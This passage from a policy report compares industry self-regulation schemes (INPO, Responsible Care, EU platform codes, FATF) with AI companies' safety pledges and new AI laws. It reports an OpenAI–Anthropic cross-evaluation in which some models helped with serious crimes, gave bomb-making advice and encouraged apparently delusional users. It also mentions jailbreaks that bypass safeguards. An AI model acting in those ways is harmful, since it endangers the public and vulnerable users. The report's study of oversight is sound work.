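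INPO probably made American plants safer, but it supplemented a regulator that could close them. We may soon learn more about how well it works with less regulatory support, because in 2026 the NRC was planning to inspect plants less. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, justified the plan by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

Operators in other countries belong to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which also runs peer reviews. Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant in Japan, was a member, but this did not prevent the meltdowns there in 2011. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's system for governing nuclear power before the accident encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", so serious safety problems persisted even though the formal procedures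 were followed. This finding is about Japan's whole system, so it doesn't show how much WANO's reviews were at fault. But WANO cannot count on the kind of support that INPO had from the NRC at Peach Bottom, because its members answer to many different national regulators.

### The chemical industry's code

The American chemical industry also had to repair its reputation after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

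In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. All the association's members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, had to take part. The codes prescribed procedures but let each company decide what results to aim for. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases, but the code did not specify how much. A company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

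Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outside check was required. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the code.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their toxic chemical emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could observe the industry before and after the programme began. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members by 1996.

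A raw comparison would have been misleading because members were larger than non-members and made different products. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. A facility that emitted more than expected got a worse score. They combined the facility scores for each company and measured yearly changes in both the combined score and total emissions.

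They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In a newspaper interview, Lenox went further, saying members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). Dirtier companies were more likely to join, so members should have had more easy improvements to make.

Later research on individual plants similarly found that those whose owners took part in Responsible Care did not cut their pollution more than comparable plants whose owners stayed out. In several versions of the analysis, the participants' air pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for scale, rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to the other plants. The average for all plants was falling by about 6 percent a year.

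These findings call for caution because companies chose whether to join, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for that. Responsible Care also asked members to help their suppliers and customers improve. If this worked, some of the benefit went to non-members, and the comparison would understate the programme's effect. The research measured routine pollution. The programme may have made another Bhopal less likely, but such accidents are too rare to judge this from ten years of data.

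The National Commission gave a more favourable account. It cited research suggesting that executives from leading companies put pressure on laggards at industry meetings, and that this did more for the programme than the threat of expulsion. Both accounts could be true. Peer pressure may well get companies to adopt the code, but emissions could still stay the same because the code did not require any particular reduction.

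The association later added outside verification and a disciplinary system, so we can't tell from the improvement Andrew King saw afterwards how much outside verification would have achieved without penalties.

### Why the two programmes differed

Companies in both industries shared a reputation, so that alone cannot explain the difference. But the shared reputation mattered more for nuclear safety than for chemical pollution. Every nuclear operator feared a meltdown at somebody else's plant. A chemical company that emitted slightly too much solvent did its competitors little harm, so they had little reason to confront it.

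The nuclear operators also knew far more about one another. Their engineers had walked through the plants they judged, whereas a chemical executive at an industry meeting had only the other company's self-assessment. There were fewer nuclear operators, and they used similar technology, so a good practice at one plant usually made sense at another.

Competition probably mattered as well. When INPO began, American electric utilities mostly had their own territories and did not compete for customers, so an operator could lend its best engineer to a struggling plant without losing business to it. Chemical companies, by contrast, sell to the same buyers. But nuclear operators have kept sharing safety information even though some now compete in electricity markets, so competition does not necessarily end cooperation that is already well established.

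Finally, INPO and the original version of Responsible Care differed in what followed a bad review. INPO's findings could raise an operator's insurance premiums and, in serious cases, reach a regulator with the power to close the plant. Under Responsible Care, a company that made no progress could expect an offer of help.

The two industries differed on all these conditions, so comparing them cannot show which condition mattered most. The comparison does suggest that a code, annual self-assessments and meetings of executives are not enough.

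### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

AI companies have tried reviewing each other at least once. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared them with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the ordinary developer APIs, and each relaxed some external safety filters so that the other could test the models themselves. For the largest part of the work, Anthropic had an AI agent play out thousands of invented scenarios with the models. Another AI model scored the conversations, with the tested model's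 name hidden in nearly all cases.

Anthropic's tests found problems in its own models as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with serious crimes, and gave simulated users detailed advice on making bombs or attacking sports events, often after a simple request. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours, though it resisted more. It was also one of the two models most likely to encourage a user who seemed to be suffering from delusions. Bowman and colleagues concluded that none of the models was "egregiously misaligned", meaning that none pursued seriously harmful aims of its own.

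OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind and said this approach would help ensure that companies keep testing their models in new ways. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, which it said had improved substantially in some of the same areas.

This exercise shows that two fierce competitors can, at least once, criticise each other in public without falling out. They exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, and they chose conditions that made candour fairly low-risk. The models were already on sale, so testing them revealed few secrets and could not delay a launch. Anthropic could not use tests that needed access to the models' private reasoning, and warned against precise comparisons because it knew its own models better. Neither company examined how the other trained its models, protected them from theft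 or decided when to release them.

INPO's inspectors see inside the plant, and in return they keep what they find from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic published what they found when they tested each other's models, but they mostly saw what any customer could see. Most of the AI companies' pledges are about what happens inside the company, such as testing before release, so this kind of exercise can reveal that a model behaves badly but usually not that a company has broken a pledge.

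### Do AI developers share a fate?

A bad enough AI accident would probably hurt every developer, because governments might restrict the whole industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses what an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's shared reputation. But most failures will be smaller. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, a competitor can gain its customers the same day. Trout also says that developers see the race for market share as a matter of survival, and that this race leads them to invest too little in safety.

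| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies, early Responsible Care | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes | After a disaster, but hardly for routine pollution | After a disaster; smaller failures may help rivals |
| Number of companies | 26 in 2010 | About 180 | A handful |
| Competition for customers | Little at first, some now | Yes | Intense |
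| Who looks inside the company | Staff from other operators, and the regulator | The company itself | Mostly the company itself or evaluators it hires |
| Role of insurers | Premiums depend on the review | None in the programme | No equivalent of the nuclear mutual |

It helps that there are few frontier developers, but new companies can enter the market. Nuclear power now has the same problem. Dozens of companies, many started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully and that it first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Others were open to joining, and INPO was in talks with many more companies outside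 the pilot. But the newcomers had not lived through Three Mile Island as operators, and some saw INPO as more red tape. An AI company that enters the market after the others have agreed on a system of reviews might take the same view.

An insurer could give AI developers a stronger financial interest in one another's safety. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, points out that insurance can make people more careless, because someone else pays for the damage. Insurers can counteract this by charging riskier customers more, monitoring them, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the carelessness, and in some industries they have not. Some insurers have set their prices too low to win customers, and others have encouraged box-ticking.

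For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few large developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The companies would then have a reason to watch one another closely, as nuclear operators do. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy this cover.

The comparison with NEIL is weak in one respect, because NEIL mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants, which a meltdown would destroy. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, the developer's data centres would be untouched and nearly all the losses would fall on other people. The developer would bear those losses only if the victims could sue it successfully and it had enough money to pay.

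### Secrets and competition law

An INPO-style review of an AI company would also expose valuable secrets. To judge whether a developer had tested a new model properly, reviewers might need to see what the model could do before its release, how the company trained it and where the company's security was weak. INPO draws most of its inspectors from other operators and sends them back afterwards. An AI researcher who spent two weeks reviewing a rival would likewise return to their own company with knowledge of the rival's methods.

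Oil companies raised similar concerns when the National Commission suggested that they set up their own version of INPO. Their technology varied more than that of nuclear plants, and the federal official in charge of offshore drilling warned that companies might not want inspectors to see confidential designs. The commission recommended that the new body use its own staff along with experts on loan, and that it protect proprietary information. For AI, it might be safer to leave out the experts on loan, or to let them help write the questions without seeing the answers. But this would lose some of the benefit of peer review, since visiting engineers also take good ideas home.

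INPO also limits what it passes on. It removes a plant's name before sharing lessons from that plant's experience with others. It does not share data about electricity markets, and members must not use its information to gain a competitive advantage. In recent years, American export controls have restricted what it can send to WANO. AI companies in different countries could face similar restrictions, especially if the most useful safety information also revealed how to build a more capable model.

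Competition law also limits how far an industry can punish its own members. Oil executives wanted assurances that even joint safety work would not expose them to claims under these laws. INPO largely avoids the problem because the insurer and the regulator impose the heaviest penalties. For AI companies, the risk would depend on what they promise. Comparing the results of safety tests probably does little to reduce competition. The legal risk may be greatest for the promises that would matter most in an emergency, such as agreeing to delay their next models. Companies that did this would be keeping products off the market together, which could look like a cartel even if their motive were safety.

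AI companies can share warnings more easily than grades. A company that discovered a new way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards could tell its competitors without revealing how it trained its model. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI developers, would be a natural place to do this. Half of the lessons Simpson and colleagues offer to consortia like the Forum come from nuclear power, where INPO has sent out warnings of this kind for decades. These warnings help companies that want to be careful, but they don't show whether any company is keeping its promises.

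If the Forum or a similar body were to review its members, it would also need to stay out of politics. INPO does no public or legislative work to promote nuclear power, because this could damage its credibility. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying for the oil companies. One industry representative told the National Commission that the Institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet.

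## Whether review needs law or penalties behind it

An insurer and a regulator acted on INPO's findings, so we can't tell from its record what the reviews would have achieved alone. Other schemes began with little enforcement and gained more later, so their results before and after can be compared. The European Union ran two voluntary codes for online platforms for years before bringing them under a law with large fines. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, relied on peer review for about a decade before it began publishing lists of countries that fell short.

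### The EU hate speech code: counting removals

In May 2016 Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube signed a code promoted by the European Commission, the EU's executive. They promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts that broke the rules. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025) counts 12 commitments in the code and explains that the Commission added a monitoring exercise to give the companies a reason to keep them.

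For about six weeks in each round, civil society groups and a few public bodies looked for posts they considered illegal under national law. They reported the posts and recorded how quickly the platform responded, whether it removed the post and whether it told them the outcome. They sent some reports through the form open to any user and others through channels reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise. If a platform ignored an ordinary report, the group often sent it again through the reserved channel to see whether the result changed. According to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), 36 organisations from 21 countries sent 3,634 reports that year.

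This method needs no access to the company's records, because anyone can see whether a post is still online. The table gives the share of reported posts that the platforms removed.

| Results published | All companies | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 59% | 66.5% | 66% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 70% | 79.8% | 75% | 45.7% |
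| February 2019 | 72% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| October 2021 | 62.5% | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 63.6% | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |
| April 2026, new method | 60.6% | – | – | – |

The rise from 28 to 70 percent in just over a year is one of the fastest improvements under any voluntary scheme. But the companies were also responding to a law Germany was preparing, which threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for mishandling complaints about illegal posts. Most of the improvement came before the law passed in June 2017, when the companies could already see it coming.

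The later decline is harder to explain. The average removal rate fell by more than eight percentage points between 2020 and 2021, and the share of reports that companies reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90.4 percent in 2020 to 64.4 percent in 2022. During those years the EU was negotiating and then adopting a much stronger law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), so the prospect of legislation did not prevent the decline. Even at 64.4 percent, the companies were still keeping their main promise under the code, which was to review a majority of reports within 24 hours.

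The removal rate is an imperfect measure. The monitors' reports were not a representative sample, and the platforms did not always agree that a post was illegal. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5 percent of the cases it received, and YouTube disputed 3 percent. A platform that removed every reported post would get a perfect score but also delete some lawful speech.

Platforms also treated the experts better than the public. In 2022 the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for reports made through trusted channels than for ordinary reports, up from 13.5 points a year earlier. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes a similar gap found by digiQ, a Slovak group that took part in the monitoring. Platforms removed over 85 percent of the illegal content that digiQ flagged through expert channels, but Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal posts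 reported through the public channel. Reviewers who use a special channel may therefore learn mostly how a company treats reviewers. AI companies could likewise give outside evaluators more careful answers, or a more careful version of a model, than they give customers.

#### After the code came under the law

The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. In January 2025 the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed a revised version of the hate speech code under this law. Companies can still choose whether to sign, but the Commission's *Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* explains that adherence may count as a suitable way of reducing risk under the DSA. Seven of the 12 signatories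 are large enough to need an independent audit of their adherence every year.

The first round of monitoring after the change ran in November and December 2025. It drew on 3,356 reports from 41 organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published X's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). In *Online Hate Moderation*, Szczepanski (2026) notes that the platforms removed 60.6 percent of the reported content and reviewed 57.7 percent of the reports within 24 hours. Both figures are slightly lower than in 2022.

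The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns against this comparison because the method has changed significantly. Every platform that received reports, except X (formerly Twitter), also disputed a significant share of them or considered them mistaken, often because the monitors had used the wrong channel. The figures therefore can't show that legal backing made the platforms slower. But they give no sign of a large improvement either, and the target is still only 50 percent within 24 hours.

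The code had 12 signatories both before and after the change, and all of them submitted self-assessments and agreed to the monitoring. They would have gained little by leaving, since the DSA requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content whether or not they have signed the code.

### The disinformation code: reports, criticism and departures

The EU's other code, on disinformation, dates from 2018. Most disinformation is legal, so monitors could not report false posts and count how many were removed. The companies instead described their own efforts, such as labelling political advertisements, closing fake accounts and working with fact-checkers.

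The Commission's 2020 assessment found that platforms applied the code unevenly across countries, lacked shared definitions and supplied too little data for anyone to judge whether their measures worked. A stronger code followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and more detailed reporting. When the first reports under it appeared in February 2023, the Commission publicly singled out Twitter's as short on data and lacking information on its work with fact-checkers.

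Twitter left the code that May. By then it had a new owner, Elon Musk, and had cut much of its staff, so the criticism may not have been the reason. The code had no penalty for leaving, but Twitter could not opt out of the DSA, whose duties for the largest platforms began to apply three months later. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under that law over its misleading "verified" badges, its poor archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data. The fine was for breaking the law, not for leaving the code, though the code had also covered transparency about advertising and access for researchers.

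The code itself came under the DSA in July 2025. The prospect of legal status seems to have led at least one signatory to promise less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, and that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the code came under the DSA. The timing fits the argument that companies retreat from promises when a regulator might enforce them. But Google might have withdrawn anyway, since fact-checking had also become politically unpopular in the United States, where Meta announced that same month that it would end its own programme.

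Companies have kept reporting. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* describes the first reports since the conversion, in which signatories set out the measures they say they are taking. These are still self-reports, but the largest platforms now also need an independent audit of their adherence. The two codes suggest that, at least in the first year, law does more to keep companies under review than to improve their performance. Membership stayed steady where the code largely restated legal duties and shrank where it asked for more.

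### The Financial Action Task Force: review with a public list

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 recommendations, which are not legally binding, cover which laws governments should pass, which agencies they should set up and what they should require of their banks. Its evaluations follow much the same steps as an OECD peer review. Experts from other governments and international bodies rate both a country's laws and how well they work.

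The FATF's founding members considered public blacklists but chose peer pressure instead. They changed their minds in 2000 and adopted the present system in 2010. Countries with too many failing grades now get time to improve, and the FATF publicly names those that do too little. Most go on the "grey list", which is for countries that have promised to fix specific problems and carries no formal restrictions.

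Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks impose the penalty on blacklisted countries. Banks have to check their customers and look harder at risky ones, and regulators fine them if they don't. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Julia Morse put the fines for such failures at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks can't easily work out how risky a whole country is, so a public list from a credible body is useful to them. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop dealing with it. The country's own banks, which rarely lobby for tighter regulation, then do so to get it off the list.

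Morse measured how quickly countries passed strong laws against financing terrorism. In 2009, about 20 percent of the countries that the FATF never listed had such a law, and none of those it later listed did. Nearly all the listed countries adopted one within five years of listing, while an unlisted country had only about a 25 percent chance of doing so over a similar period. The countries that relied most on cross-border banking moved fastest, as one would expect if banks were applying the pressure. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, took longer than several countries that were.

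These differences are very large, but the FATF listed the countries with the weakest laws, which had the most left to do. It also gave each country specific problems to fix and regularly checked its progress. Some of the effect could come from this guidance and monitoring, which the managerial camp would also recommend. The pattern among countries that depend on foreign banks is the best evidence that the financial threat of being listed mattered too.

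#### Does listing really cost countries money?

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty exists. Morse's estimate implied that listing cut international bank lending to a country by about 14 percent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned this. In a later, fuller analysis, they pointed out that missing data had reduced Morse's sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included the rest, the effect on lending was close to zero. They also found no clear harm to foreign direct investment, inflows of portfolio investment or World Bank aid. Banks use dozens of lists, some of which conflict, and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from one more warning about a whole country.

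Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, reached a different answer by using more frequent data and testing for a sudden change when the FATF publishes its decision. They found that grey-listing cut banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. The losses fell mainly on developing and emerging economies and on countries more open to trade and foreign capital. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back.

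The newer study is better suited to finding a short, sharp effect, which quarterly averages over many years could easily hide. But results in this field vary with the sample and the method. Governments may be acting on the threat of listing even though economists disagree about its effects. Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that officials fear the lists and pass laws to avoid them, but regard this fear as a shared belief that goes beyond the evidence. If they are right, a review can influence participants through a penalty they only expect, as long as nobody tests that expectation.

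#### Laws on paper

A country can get off the FATF's list by passing laws, which is easier than catching money launderers. FATF (2022) reviewed the results of its own evaluations and found that the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations had risen from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent. Yet 97 percent of the 120 countries evaluated had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering in banks and other businesses, and only 10 percent supervised those businesses effectively. About half had adequate rules for revealing who really owns a company, but only 9 percent applied them well. The FATF concluded that many countries were taking a "tick box" approach.

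Such figures don't mean that the laws are useless. Police cannot prosecute anyone for financing terrorism where it isn't a crime, and some governments had not had time to put new policies into practice. Morse said that countries with comprehensive laws later suffered fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks, but warned that governments worried about terrorism may have taken other precautions as well as passing the laws. Nobody has good data on how much money laundering takes place. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise say their results concern financial pressure, not whether crime fell.

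The FATF has responded by making its evaluations more frequent and giving more weight to results, starting with the round that began in late 2025. This may make the reviews more honest but also more disputed, because governments disagree about how to measure effectiveness.

Market pressure also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Some banks respond to risk by leaving small, poor countries altogether, because the business there isn't worth the trouble of checking it. For a time, no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The FATF has asked banks to be more selective about which customers they drop, but it can't make them return.

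Publishing a bad grade for an AI company would not automatically create the same pressure. Banks act on the FATF's list because their own regulators can fine them, so the market penalty depends on public law. A cloud provider, insurer or large customer would have a similar reason to act on an AI company's grade only if ignoring it could harm them. The list also targets countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. A leading AI developer may be in the opposite position, with customers who would find it hard to switch.

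### When companies follow through

The platforms and the FATF show what happened when the backing for a whole scheme changed. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, instead compared individual American industrial sites under the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel counted accepting this offer as a commitment to self-regulation, and examined which sites then improved their compliance.

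Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, much like the laggards in the Bologna peer groups. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's sense of obligation but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

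The research distinguished surveillance from threats and found that inspection helped companies follow through, but that a direct threat at the moment of commitment was associated with weaker follow-through. This complicates the view that detection and penalties reinforce each other. Threatened companies may promise only what will make the threat go away. Or the companies that came forward unprompted may already have been more conscientious, in which case the threat itself did not weaken follow-through. The research used existing records, not a randomized experiment, so it cannot fully separate these explanations.

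AI companies have usually signed their pledges at the invitation of governments that were considering regulation. This is a reason to expect less from the signatures and to put more effort into inspection afterwards.

### What AI law now requires

Until 2025, almost nothing in AI companies' safety pledges was enforceable. California, New York and the EU have since made some of these pledges legal requirements, most importantly the pledge to publish a safety framework. The two state laws apply mainly to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

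| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | For the most capable models: write a safety framework, assess severe risks and report on each model to the EU's AI Office |
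| Incidents | Report to the state, normally within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
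| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties under the Act since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 comes closest to making a voluntary pledge enforceable. It requires developers to have the safety framework that the Seoul signatories promised and to follow it, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as how the developer sets its risk thresholds and whether it uses outside evaluators, but mostly leaves the content to the developer. A developer can therefore comply by setting a very high threshold and staying within it.

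An early dispute over SB 53 shows how much can depend on the wording of a company's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. SB 53 allows a court to settle such a dispute, which before 2026 would have been only about whether a company had kept its word.

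Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The code gives signatories an accepted way to show that they comply, while other companies have to find their own. The Commission can demand information, test a model and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw it from the European market. These powers are much stronger than a peer reviewer's, but the Commission had held them for only four months by December 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

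The American laws could also change before anyone has learned much from them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main requirements of the state laws into federal law and then override the states. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the plan clause by clause. The plan included annual independent audits and a compulsory federal evaluation before release, which both go further than a voluntary pledge. But the evaluators, at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could not block a model, and a company could release it if they missed their deadline. The force of the requirement would therefore depend on how many staff the centre had.

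Khan's larger worry was timing. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but there is no agreed method yet for measuring some of the risks that federal evaluators would have to assess, such as loss of control over a model. Companies might then operate for several years without working state laws or a working federal replacement. Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a rival one that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

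### Does legal exposure make companies promise less?

Once promises have legal consequences, an AI company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to promise as little as possible. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for skipping a precise test it committed to run before every release, but it is much safer if it committed only to "appropriate" testing. Even without such a statute, a specific public promise can create risk under consumer-protection law. Lawyers could also advise the company to disclose little, because a frank account of a model's dangers may later help somebody who sues it.

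Google's withdrawal from the fact-checking commitments fits this account, as do some reactions to the EU's AI code. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. INPO keeps its findings from the public for a similar reason.

But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU code knowing that fines would become possible a year later. A company that refuses to sign still has legal duties under the AI Act. The size of the penalty also matters. A maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny under a law whose main provisions cover only companies that earn more than $500 million a year. A fine too small to deter a breach is probably also too small to explain much of a company's silence, although the company may worry more about private lawsuits and bad publicity.

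Comparing safety frameworks from before and after January 2026 would give a better answer. If legal exposure discourages promises, companies covered by SB 53's main provisions should have replaced specific, checkable commitments with vaguer ones more often than developers too small to be covered. The comparison would be rough, because small and large developers differ in other ways and several companies were already revising their frameworks for other reasons.

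The law can also reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what a framework must contain, in enough detail that every company has to disclose the same things. For information that is truly dangerous or commercially sensitive, Khan suggests giving a regulator the complete version in confidence and letting someone other than the company settle disputes over what to withhold from the public. SB 53 does some of this. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then check whether the removed material was sensitive or merely embarrassing.

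## How AI companies' pledges have fared under outside checks

Investigators with legal powers have only recently been able to examine AI companies' safety promises, so most of the evidence on whether companies kept their promises comes from outsiders using public documents. Academics and campaigners have scored the companies, and the OECD has collected companies' own reports without scoring them. None of this was peer review, because no company had to judge another or answer another's questions.

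### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven were original signatories, eight joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company could influence its own score by deciding what to disclose.

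Two members of the team separately scored every company on every item. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of their products. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

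A company got a zero if the search found too little public evidence, so a company with a zero may still have done the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the top six and averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. This does not show that membership made them more diligent, because most were large developers that had signed early, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better.

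Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model. A company could earn one point for describing its cybersecurity, one for having a programme to detect insider threats, and one for limiting which staff could reach the weights. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM. The commitment was a poor fit for some signatories because they hardly develop models of their own. Companies also have a better reason to stay silent here than on other commitments, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But for each of the three items, at least one company earned the point, so some disclosure was possible.

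Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those without models that produce either passed automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but doing so also helps them advertise. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

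A year after the first companies signed, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Companies had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, but the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. The commitment was worded loosely enough that these programmes arguably still complied.

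The 52 percent is not a compliance rate, because companies sometimes scored zero for work they had done and sometimes earned points for very little. It also doesn't measure what the pledge changed, since nobody recorded what the companies would have done without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they changed anything.

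#### After the change of administration

The Biden administration had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements, and IBM used its statement to argue against compulsory outside audits. The article gives no answer from the other seven.

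A company that refuses to comment may not have dropped its promises. In January 2025, Google still sent a campaign group an update that went through the White House commitments by number. But the commitments had no reporting cycle, so once the administration that had asked for them left office, journalists and campaigners had to keep asking companies about their progress.

### The 2024 elections accord

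The Brennan Center for Justice, the New York University policy institute that heard from Google, was also following up on a second pledge. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and other technology companies had signed this accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, agreeing on how to deal with deceptive AI content about that year's elections. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner had written to the signatories to ask what they were doing, and some of them had also posted progress updates online.

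On 18 December 2024 the centre asked signatories what they had done to meet each numbered commitment, and it later published replies online. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) came 12 days after the deadline, described the company's general work on AI safety and did not mention elections. Arm, a chip designer, wrote about technical standards for tracing where digital content comes from. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, answered within hours and pointed to an update it had published in October. Asked about the accord, Google also referred the centre to an existing update.

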